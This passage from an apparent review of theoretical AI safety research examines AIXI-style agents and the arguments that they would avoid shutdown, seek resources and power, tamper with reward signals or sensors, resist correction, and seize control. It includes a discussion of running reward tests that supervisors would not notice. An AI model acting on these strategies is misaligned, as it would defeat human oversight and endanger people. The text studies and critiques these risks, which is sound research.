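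Wyeth and Hutter doubt, however, that missing probability always means death, since it could also mean that a hypothesis has failed to make a prediction. They suggest treating it as ignorance, and study an agent that assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know. If rewards are non-negative and can be zero, this agent values every policy the same as an agent that treats missing probability as death, so it avoids shutdown just as strongly. A third option is to ignore programs that stop predicting and rescale the remaining probabilities. An agent that did this could represent shutdown only as an endless run of zero reward.

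Experience can also weaken AIXI's belief that it is in danger. Suppose that two programs are equally likely at the start, one with a 2% risk of shutdown at each step and one with no risk. After the agent has survived 100 steps, the risky program's probability has fallen from 50% to about 12%. If the takeover opportunity from the earlier example arises then, with 100 steps left, the agent complies because complying is worth about 75. If the same opportunity had arisen at the start, complying would have been worth only about 57, and the agent would have chosen the takeover, worth 63.

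Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path tends to zero, even if the true risk remains, because it can never observe its own death. But it may still believe that actions it has always avoided, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. Similarly, AIXI doesn't learn that an off switch is harmless by surviving beside one that nobody has pressed, so it could still have a reason to disable the switch.

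### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resource-seeking formally by dividing the universe into regions. The agent's actions in each region change that region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to all of that region's possible states.

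Suppose an agent is indifferent to a particular region but can extract resources from it by a method that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels do with the energy used to make them. Suppose also that these resources would let the agent achieve a higher total elsewhere than the best it could achieve without any resources from the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. The proof is simple, because spare resources never hurt an agent that can leave them unused.

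An agent that cares mildly about the region still takes its resources if they are useful enough elsewhere. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by $\Delta u$, the agent takes the resources whenever they raise the total possible elsewhere from $u$ to more than $u+\Delta u$. For example, if the difference is 5 and the resources raise the total elsewhere from 100 to 110, every optimal strategy takes them.

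Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns the cell permanently into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it gives no weight to the region where people live. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the cells in that region. If the agent gives weight to that region, it leaves at most one 0 there and turns the other 0s into 1s or burns them. In both cases, people who care about a particular pattern of 0s and 1s will probably lose it.

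Some writers have argued that a powerful AI system would trade with people, or would leave them alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. In this model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more resources than force would. Abundance elsewhere doesn't protect people either, because the agent can take those resources and Earth's too. Anyone who concludes that it would spare the Earth must argue that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

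Their reply is convincing for an agent that nobody can resist. Resistance would make resources harder to take, so a machine that was not much more powerful than humanity might do better by trading. The model also assumes a perfect maximiser that stands outside its world and knows how that world works. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can represent the agent's death only crudely and cannot show when a limited machine would start to behave this way.

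Even so, the model strengthens the case that AIXI would seek resources, because the model's agent also seeks them, even though it has goals about the state of the world and receives no reward signal. The conclusion is therefore not just a result of how AIXI defines reward.

### Whether power helps under most goals

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises theorems of this kind in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. According to another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Thorstad finds that they do not strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney adds that the theorems assume too much about the agent's goals or surroundings to establish a general thesis, and he looks for a result with weaker assumptions.

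Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random under three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, any assignment of utilities is possible, and the agent almost certainly does not value all outcomes equally. The agent's power in a given position is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about from there.

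If position A offers everything position B offers and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose A than B. If A extends B's options in every direction, so that the agent could make any outcome it favours more likely, it chooses A with probability 1. Survival is a special case, because a destroyed agent has no options, while a surviving one could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

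The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.

Real choices rarely fit these conditions, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers A, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while B gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that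 wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance, compared with 1/3 under A.

In the takeover example, too, neither option includes the other. Complying offers early reward that the takeover gives up, so Tarsney's positive results don't settle the choice, which depends on the specific numbers.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximisers would be tempted to seek such power unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required a large sacrifice. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world of many strong rivals. He also does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Their training might give them goals that make them averse to seeking power.

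### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

An agent could also cause a disaster simply by pursuing a badly specified objective very effectively. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In their model, the designer cannot write down the true reward function exactly, so they fix a proxy in advance. The agent knows its environment well enough to find the policy that maximises this proxy.

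Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot that acts without any information about its environment or the designer's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world in ways that have nothing to do with what people value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^{\dagger}$ set between these two levels. To reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

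$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\!\left(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\right)$$

- $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$.
- $p$ measures attainability. For each outcome, take the best chance a capable agent has of bringing it about, averaged over possible environments. $p$ is the highest such figure for any outcome.
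- $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best objective chosen without information.
- $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares two biased coins that land heads with the two probabilities shown.

The factor $1/p$ appears because, if the agent probably can't attain a given good outcome, the proxy must also rank the alternatives correctly. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the designer needs a list of roughly a million good outcomes.

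Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes, which would make a safe proxy impractical. The size of the bound depends heavily on these estimates. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and one-in-a-billion attainability, the formula gives a minimum of only about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A safe proxy might need far more, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the amount is prohibitive.

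The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Human values are not independent in this way, since someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous, and leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

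AIXI's objective is fixed in the relevant sense because it always maximises the sum of the rewards it receives, even if people change what they reward. The theorem shows that, under these assumptions, such an agent's success at maximising the proxy would lead to bad outcomes. It does not show that the agent would resist shutdown.

Limiting the agent's capability can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if the agent stays close enough to policies chosen without information. They do not say how much improvement to expect in practice. Their results also don't cover an objective that people keep correcting while the agent works, or the many AI systems whose parameters are fixed before release. Such a system is not explicitly maximising a reward when people use it, though it might behave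 as if it were.

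## Wireheading: when the agent takes over its own reward signal

A badly written objective can lead to disaster even if the agent pursues it faithfully. A reward maximiser can also ignore the objective and wirehead, which means gaining reward by controlling the reward signal or its sensors instead of doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. The name comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode. The rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

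Wireheading is narrower than reward hacking, which covers any exploitation of a loophole in a reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) limits the term to tampering with how the reward is measured. If a chess program earns points for captures and so chases pawns while losing its games, it is exploiting a poorly chosen reward. It is wireheading only if it interferes with how the points are counted.

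### Three kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the process that produces reward into parts, each of which the agent can interfere with. A reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, turns information about the world into a number. Sensors supply the information, and people may correct the function as they see how the agent behaves.

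| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward function | A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. |
| The function's inputs | A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. |
| The people who correct the function | An agent keeps away from its user so that the user cannot correct a mistaken reward function. |

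Everitt and colleagues cite the hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something like this by influencing users' emotions to get more "likes".

The distinction matters because a defence against one kind of tampering may not work against another. AIXI does not make this distinction, because it receives only the final reward number. Rewriting the reward function, falsifying a sensor reading and manipulating a human are all ways to increase that number.

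### Tracing the motive through a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse tampering. These diagrams show an agent's actions, its rewards and the relevant facts about the world as points joined by arrows from cause to effect. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. It can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards.

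Let $A_1$ be the agent's first action, $S_2$ the next state of the world, $\Theta_2$ the reward function in use at that point and $R_2$ the reward. If the agent can affect the function, there are two paths:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

People want the agent to earn reward by improving the world, along the path through $S_2$, rather than by tampering with its reward function, along the path through $\Theta_2$. An arrow shows only that an influence is possible, so a diagram can rule out a motive but cannot prove one exists. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing it.

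Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the area})$$

where each $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds to count +1 and rocks −1, but the function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. The agent can also step on squares that flip the values directly.

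The best plan for an ordinary reward maximiser is to set the reward values of both diamonds and rocks to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3 per step, while the designers' intended function would give −1.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

The remedy is to change how the agent scores its plans. An ordinary reward maximiser asks how much reward it will receive. The alternative agent predicts what the world will be like and scores those predictions with the reward function it has now. At step $k$, the quantity it maximises changes as follows:

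$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ is different, but replacing the reward function with one that gives higher rewards no longer improves a plan's score. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

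The agent's behaviour still depends on what it assumes about its own future. If someone changes the reward function tomorrow, the agent will then pursue something different, and it may foresee this today. In the grid, the possible designs behave as follows.

| Design | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function and allows for the effect of later changes on its later actions | Avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and gathers rocks |
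| Uses the current function and plans as if it will go on following that function | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The agent that gathers only rocks shows the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted. It doesn't tamper to get more reward, but it does resist correction. The agent that gathers diamonds has no reason to preserve its reward function, so it doesn't resist correction, but it also won't protect the function from accidental damage.

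These results depend on assumptions that could easily fail. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not which reward function is installed.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat people's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. Under similar assumptions, such an agent wants more informative evidence. This is usually good, but it could lead the agent to interrogate its user by force.

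AIXI cannot use the remedy as it stands, because its rewards come from outside and it has no reward function to apply to imagined futures. A designer would have to supply a reward function that works on the agent's own predictions, which raises the same difficulty as MIRI's diamond program. Designers could instead isolate or encrypt the reward machinery, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect that to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

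### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an agent that can falsify its own inputs. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The world returns an observation, and the box runs the program on it before passing the result to the agent:

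$$o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

Here $o^{e}_t$ is what the world sends, $d_t$ is the agent's program, and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. At the start, the program leaves everything unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan much as AIXI does but value different things.

**The reward-seeking agent.** This agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument. Let $p$ be the probability that the box works and $r$ the average reward without it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ a step. Not using it is worth at most $pr+(1-p)$, which generously assumes a perfect score if there is no working box. The box is therefore certain to be better when

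$$p>pr+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8 per step, the agent uses the box once it is more than 83% sure that the box works. If honest work earns 0.5, the threshold is 67%.

The real threshold may be much lower, because the calculation assigns no reward to a failed attempt. If honest work yields a reward of 0.8 whether or not the box works, and trying a broken box still yields 0.6, the agent should try the box whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5.

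Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. He adds that the arguments don't depend on AIXI's universal prior, so a machine with limited computation could reach the same conclusion. But it would have to discover the box first. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make $p$ as high as necessary, while AIXI explores only where it expects the information to be useful.

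The **goal-seeking agent** gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with each step of delay. It uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal. If faking takes 3 steps and the real task takes 10, the agent will try faking even if the chance that it works is only slightly above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

**The prediction-seeking agent** earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It uses the delusion box to make its observations regular, such as an endless row of zeros. The agent makes fewer mistakes learning that its world contains a delusion box than it would learning exactly which world it is in, and once it has learned about the box, it need never make another mistake.

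The **knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It cannot use observations it wrote itself to distinguish one world with a delusion box from another, so it has to look at the real world to learn more. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not consistently use the box once it knows its environment, and they suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

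That recommendation goes too far because, as Hibbard objects, people will want agents to do things other than gather knowledge. A knowledge-seeking agent can also fail to gather knowledge. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents browser simulations of AIXI and related agents in small grid worlds. Two knowledge-seeking agents that valued unpredictable observations got stuck on a source of random noise and stopped exploring, but one that valued changes in its own beliefs explored normally.

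The reward-seeking agent can alter only its reward and leave the camera image accurate, so it can keep watching its surroundings and planning while it receives the maximum reward. This gives it an advantage over the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which must replace their view of the world with an illusion.

### Why AIXI is not malfunctioning

If AIXI expects more reward from seizing its reward signal than from any other plan, its equation selects that plan. The equation has no term for what the rewards are meant to encourage. An agent that recognized this and went back to work would be malfunctioning, because it would be departing from its specification. Ring and Orseau make the same point when they write that, from its own perspective, an agent that seizes its signal is "just doing its job".

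More intelligence therefore doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that receives 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, while a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward. The designers had relied on the agent being unable to do this.

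In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, an agent searches a maze for a dispenser that gives rewards. One tile in the maze alters the agent's sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of roughly $10^{16}$, the largest whole number the program can safely handle. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally until the tile comes within that range, then abandons the search and goes straight to the tile. The agent evidently knew what the tile did, so the demonstration doesn't test whether an agent would discover such an opportunity for itself. A 2022 argument about ambiguous reward starts from the question of whether AIXI would learn to expect reward from the signal or from the task.

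### Hibbard's reply: value the model, not the observation

Hibbard proposes an agent that first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness matters to him. A false picture of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he values the dogs' actual state, and a delusion would make his beliefs about them less accurate.

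He works through an example in which the agent can observe a switch that is either on or off. It stays in one position for four steps and is then set at random. The agent earns a point whenever its guess matches the switch's next position. If it keeps watching, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has an even chance on the other, so its average is

$$\frac{1+1+1+0.5}{4}=0.875$$

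Hibbard's agent is scored on matching the actual position of a switch. It declines to use a delusion box, which would let it choose what it sees, because the box changes the display but not the switch. If it used the box, it could no longer track the switch, and its average score would fall to 0.5. An agent rewarded for matching the displayed position could use the same box to score 1 every time.

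Hibbard also proves that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function so that it can delude itself later. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that cannot read or change the agent's program, and an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement. It doesn't require a model-based utility function.

He acknowledges that two examples do not prove the general claim. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model does not need to observe anything, so it lacks the reason to avoid delusion that the agents in the examples had. The designer must also describe what matters before knowing what the agent's model will look like. For example, if the utility function refers to John Smith's health, the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health, and it may fail if it finds nothing.

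Everitt and Hutter identify another gap in Hibbard's argument. The agent's sensors are part of the world, so a utility function about the world can still favour delusion. An agent that assigns high utility to any state in which its reward sensor reads 1, for example, would seize the sensor. The argument therefore works only if the utility function does not depend on the condition of the sensors. They compare the choice to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers perfect illusions to anyone willing to abandon the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent with a suitable utility function would not.

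### Dewey's reply: keep the goal inside the agent

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed observation-utility agents, which calculate utility from their history of interaction instead of receiving it as a number from the environment. The agent predicts the histories that a plan could produce and scores them with its current utility function. If it considers replacing this function with one that always returns the maximum, it still uses the current function to score the resulting history, and the plan scores low because that history contains none of the things the agent currently values. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, an advanced reward maximiser may work against every attempt researchers make to stop it from wireheading, but with observation-utility agents "the problem vanishes".

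This protects the function but not necessarily the observations it uses. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also had its goal built in, but it used the delusion box because its goal depended only on what it observed. A function that also takes the agent's actions as input can do better, since the history would show that the agent had reprogrammed the box. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed rule reliably performs the task, a reward function exists that rewards the agent only while it follows that rule. They admit that it would usually be easier to program the rule directly.

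Dewey's agents can also learn what to value, by keeping a pool of possible utility functions and updating their probabilities on the evidence. Everitt and Hutter show how this learning can bring wireheading back. In their chess example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a false one, under which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose deliberately and alter its sensor to report +1. It would then conclude that the false function is right, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

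Their solution is to forbid actions that the agent expects, on average, to shift its beliefs about which utility function is right. Losing is then worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent avoids it. The agent can still learn from evidence whose content it did not arrange. The result covers only a single action. It also requires the agent to have separate beliefs about rewards and about utility functions, and the two sets of beliefs must agree whenever its sensors work properly.

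An agent that learns its goal from people could manipulate them into giving misleading evidence about that goal. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that typical actions involve neither wireheading nor manipulation, but that actions with extremely high scores on a proxy tend to involve one or the other. A powerful search for high scores would therefore find such actions, even if the agent's ordinary behaviour gave no warning.

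### Harmless or on guard

A wireheaded machine might seem useless but safe, because it already has the maximum reward and no obvious reason to do anything else. Aslanides's agent behaves this way. Once it reaches the tile, every action gives the same reward, so it has no incentive to do anything useful. If real machines behaved this way, reward seizure would be a waste of money and perhaps even a safeguard, because the machine would stop before it did anything worse.

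Ring and Orseau reach a very different conclusion when the agent can lose what it has gained. They store the agent's program in the environment, where it can be changed. In the simplest case, it can change only into a "simpleton" program that sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original agent receives 1 exactly as long as its program remains intact, so maximising reward means preserving the program. If it knows its environment, it behaves just like an agent that cares only about survival.

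Michael Cohen and Hutter write in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. A machine whose reward depends on a computer also depends on the electricity supply and on people not switching it off.

The disagreement depends on whether the agent thinks anything can still take its reward away. In the earlier takeover example, a 2% risk of shutdown between steps lowered the expected total from 100 to about 43 for an agent receiving the maximum reward. If a wireheaded agent in the same position could cut the risk to 0.1%, it would expect about 95. An agent that has to work for its reward may lose some of it while protecting itself, but a wireheaded agent receives the maximum whatever else it does. It can therefore protect itself without giving up any reward, so even a very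 small reduction in risk gives it a reason to act.

AIXI will generally assign some probability to losing its reward, because its hypothesis class includes programs in which someone cuts the reward off. Aslanides's agent faced no such threat and planned only six steps ahead, so its idleness is poor evidence of how an agent would behave if it planned far ahead in a world full of people.

An agent can guard its reward signal without attacking anyone. Ring and Orseau argue that a survival agent will sometimes stop exploring because it believes an unfamiliar action could destroy it. They also suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A weak machine might do best to keep working normally so that nobody investigates, but one that could disable its opponents at little risk would have good reason to do so. Cohen and Hutter's remark about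 infrastructure is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem. However, the argument that such an agent is harmless requires the agent to believe that nothing it does could make its reward safer.

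## The argument that advanced agents will intervene in their reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent already knew what the delusion box could do. An agent in an unfamiliar world would first have to work out that it can get reward by controlling the signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would work this out. Their idealised agent, like AIXI, has to learn from experience how its world works and what earns reward. The argument rests on six assumptions and concludes that people would lose control of the resources they need to live.

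### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box removes the problem of describing what people value, so any remaining problem must have another cause. An engineer points a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

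In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts ask why the engineer doesn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replies that the agent's program needs some rule for choosing actions, and that there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a rule that does what the sentence's author intended.

The agent therefore has to explain its past rewards. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model ("proximal" meaning near to the agent's own computation) it equals the number the camera records. The camera has always recorded the number on the box, so both models fit every past reward. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two models predict equally well does not change the ratio of their probabilities, so years of ordinary operation would not favour either one.

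The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by holding a slip of paper that reads 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model.

The proximal model is much harder to refute, because every reward reaches the agent through some physical channel. Interfering with the wire behind the camera could show that the reward is not the camera's reading, but that would only support a model even closer to the agent, such as "reward equals the number on the wire". Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from what it refers to. People send a large reward to say that something in the world pleased them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

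The same ambiguity affects an agent that infers its goal by watching people. It might conclude that people act to achieve things they care about, or that they act to make recordings of human behaviour reach its machine. Both explanations fit every recording it has. Cohen thinks an agent might start out finding the second explanation less believable than the camera model.

### What the experiment is worth

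The numbers in this example are invented. The box shows 0.6, 1,000 steps remain, and holding up the slip takes one step. Assume that the agent neglects its work during the test and earns nothing in that step if the distal model is true. The test then costs 0.6. If the proximal model is true, the agent earns 1 instead of 0.6 in that step and can leave the slip in place for the rest, which gains 1,000 × 0.4 = 400. If $p$ is the probability of the proximal model, the test is worth doing when

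$$400\,p>0.6\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{0.6}{400.6}\approx0.15\%$$

If the agent had to choose once and for all between working and covering the camera, it would need $p$ to be above 60%. The test lowers the threshold so far because a wrong guess wastes only one step.

| Change to the example | Cost if distal is true | Gain if proximal is true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
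| None | 0.6 | 400 | 0.15% |
| Only 5 steps remain | 0.6 | 2 | 23% |
| The box shows 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| The test has a 5% chance of causing a permanent shutdown | 30.6 | 350 | 8% |

### Assumption 1: the agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do

Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do very well, it must use its first attempts to form and test guesses about what earns points, and the rest to score as many as it can. Many valuable jobs also require working out what counts as success along the way. Cohen argues in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that if people can think of the camera explanation, a very advanced agent can be expected to think of it too.

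AIXI satisfies this assumption by definition, since its hypothesis class includes every computable environment. A finite agent needs only to match humans to satisfy it, so the assumption doesn't require unlimited computation.

Critics have disputed that good performance shows an agent cares about reward. One pointed out that an agent that takes control of its score will stop playing well, so the best video game player would be one that just wants to win. Another compared the agent to a monk who declines a drug even though he knows it would feel better than meditation. These objections concern whether trained systems pursue reward at all, so they don't apply to AIXI, which by definition maximises only reward.

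### Assumption 2: the agent plans rationally about what to learn

An agent should not test everything. In Cohen's example, if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than another and only the next five rewards matter, a test is a waste of time. If the hypotheses are closer in likelihood and the agent will be acting for much longer, a test that takes little effort is obviously sensible. Cohen finds it hard to see how an agent could be extremely competent without judging well which facts are worth finding out. AIXI meets this condition too, because its planning accounts for the value of information.

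The argument assumes that the agent plans rationally, but a capable agent need not do so. Cohen has designed one that violates the assumption by expecting the worst from unfamiliar actions. Agents can also violate it by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin at the end of a video game level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level as before. Its past rewards could have been for collecting the coin or for reaching the end of the level, and it had settled on the second explanation.

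Cohen replies that this kind of closed-mindedness makes an agent less capable, so it should become rarer as agents improve. This is convincing for agents that keep receiving rewards and can learn from a mistake, but an agent that no longer receives rewards cannot discover that it has settled on the wrong explanation.

### Assumption 3: the agent has no large bias against the proximal model

The agent only has to give the proximal model enough probability to make a test worthwhile, even if it favours another model. Cohen accepts that some agents would not give it that much. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess and records who won". An agent that works in the wider economy already has to understand cameras and computers, so the second kind of explanation requires little extra description.

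For AIXI, the bias is a difference in program length. If the proximal program is $b$ bits longer than the distal one, the odds in its favour are $2^{-b}$ to 1. In the example with 1,000 steps, the test is worthwhile only if the difference is at most 9 bits, and each doubling of the horizon raises this limit by one bit. If an agent planned a year ahead and could do the test in one second, the limit would be 24 bits, about three characters of ordinary computer text. Planning a century ahead would raise it to 30 bits.

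These margins are small, though they widen somewhat because the camera, wire and memory versions of the proximal model all predict the same result for the slip, so their probabilities add. A test that gave up less reward would also widen them. But program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, and a different choice can easily change the difference in length between two programs by more than 30 bits in either direction. So the assumption would be false for some versions of AIXI.

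Cohen also argues that an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would be dogmatic, and that dogmatism generally damages competence. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that merely considers the model very unlikely. Such an agent would change its mind at once if it saw the result of the slip test, but it wouldn't find the test worth running.

A designer might try to create such a bias deliberately. One of the interviewers suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replied that people would need some way to tell it, such as a button they press whenever a reward is false. A slightly longer version of the proximal model would still work, in which reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks it would be worth studying whether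 enough such complications could make an agent disregard the proximal model.

### Assumption 4: the test is cheap

The agent needs to find only one test that sacrifices little reward. Anyone who says that testing would sacrifice a lot of reward is therefore claiming that no such test exists, which is hard to establish if the agent is brilliant and has many possible actions. Cohen doubts that human operators could block every such test.

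A chess program has only a few dozen legal moves at a time and would struggle to run an experiment on the people watching it. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would give up a lot relative to what it could gain, as the 5-step row of the table illustrates. Cohen also grants that the test is impossible for an agent that has stopped receiving rewards.

Supervision could also increase the agent's expected loss from the test. In the last row of the table, a 5% chance that the test leads to a permanent shutdown raises the required probability from 0.15% to about 8%. The agent would then have a reason to look for a test that nobody would notice, such as briefly blocking the lens in a way that looks like an accident, so supervision helps only if the agent cannot find one.

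### Assumption 5: a takeover is probably possible

Cohen and colleagues assume that an achievement is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions if people cannot conceive of a theoretical argument that rules it out. They apply this assumption to lasting control of the reward signal against human opposition, which Cohen thinks would require taking over the world.

Even an agent that could only send text could choose from an enormous number of messages. Cohen cites an experiment in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human operator to give it more access. Two of the three people who played the operator agreed, although all three had expected to refuse. The experiment had only three participants and no real stakes, so it is weak evidence that a machine could gain control of the world by persuading people.

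The assumption also puts the burden of proof in an odd place. Many things that may never happen have not been proven impossible, and the lack of a proof is little evidence of how likely they are. The interviewers noted that large, capable groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world. However, those groups were not much more intelligent than their opponents, so their failures don't settle whether an advanced agent would fail too. If designers can physically isolate the agent, though, there might be a theoretical argument against a takeover.

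### Assumption 6: a sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent if winning is possible

Cohen regards this as close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". In the contest, the agent would use the available energy to protect its reward, while people want some of it to grow food.

The assumption's weak point is the word "possible". It is possible for a chess master who starts without a queen to beat a competent amateur, but the master may well lose. In a contest with the agent, people would start with control of the power stations, the weapons and the computer that runs it. The assumption is safe to make for an agent whose advantage in skill outweighs that control, but it doesn't specify how large the advantage must be.

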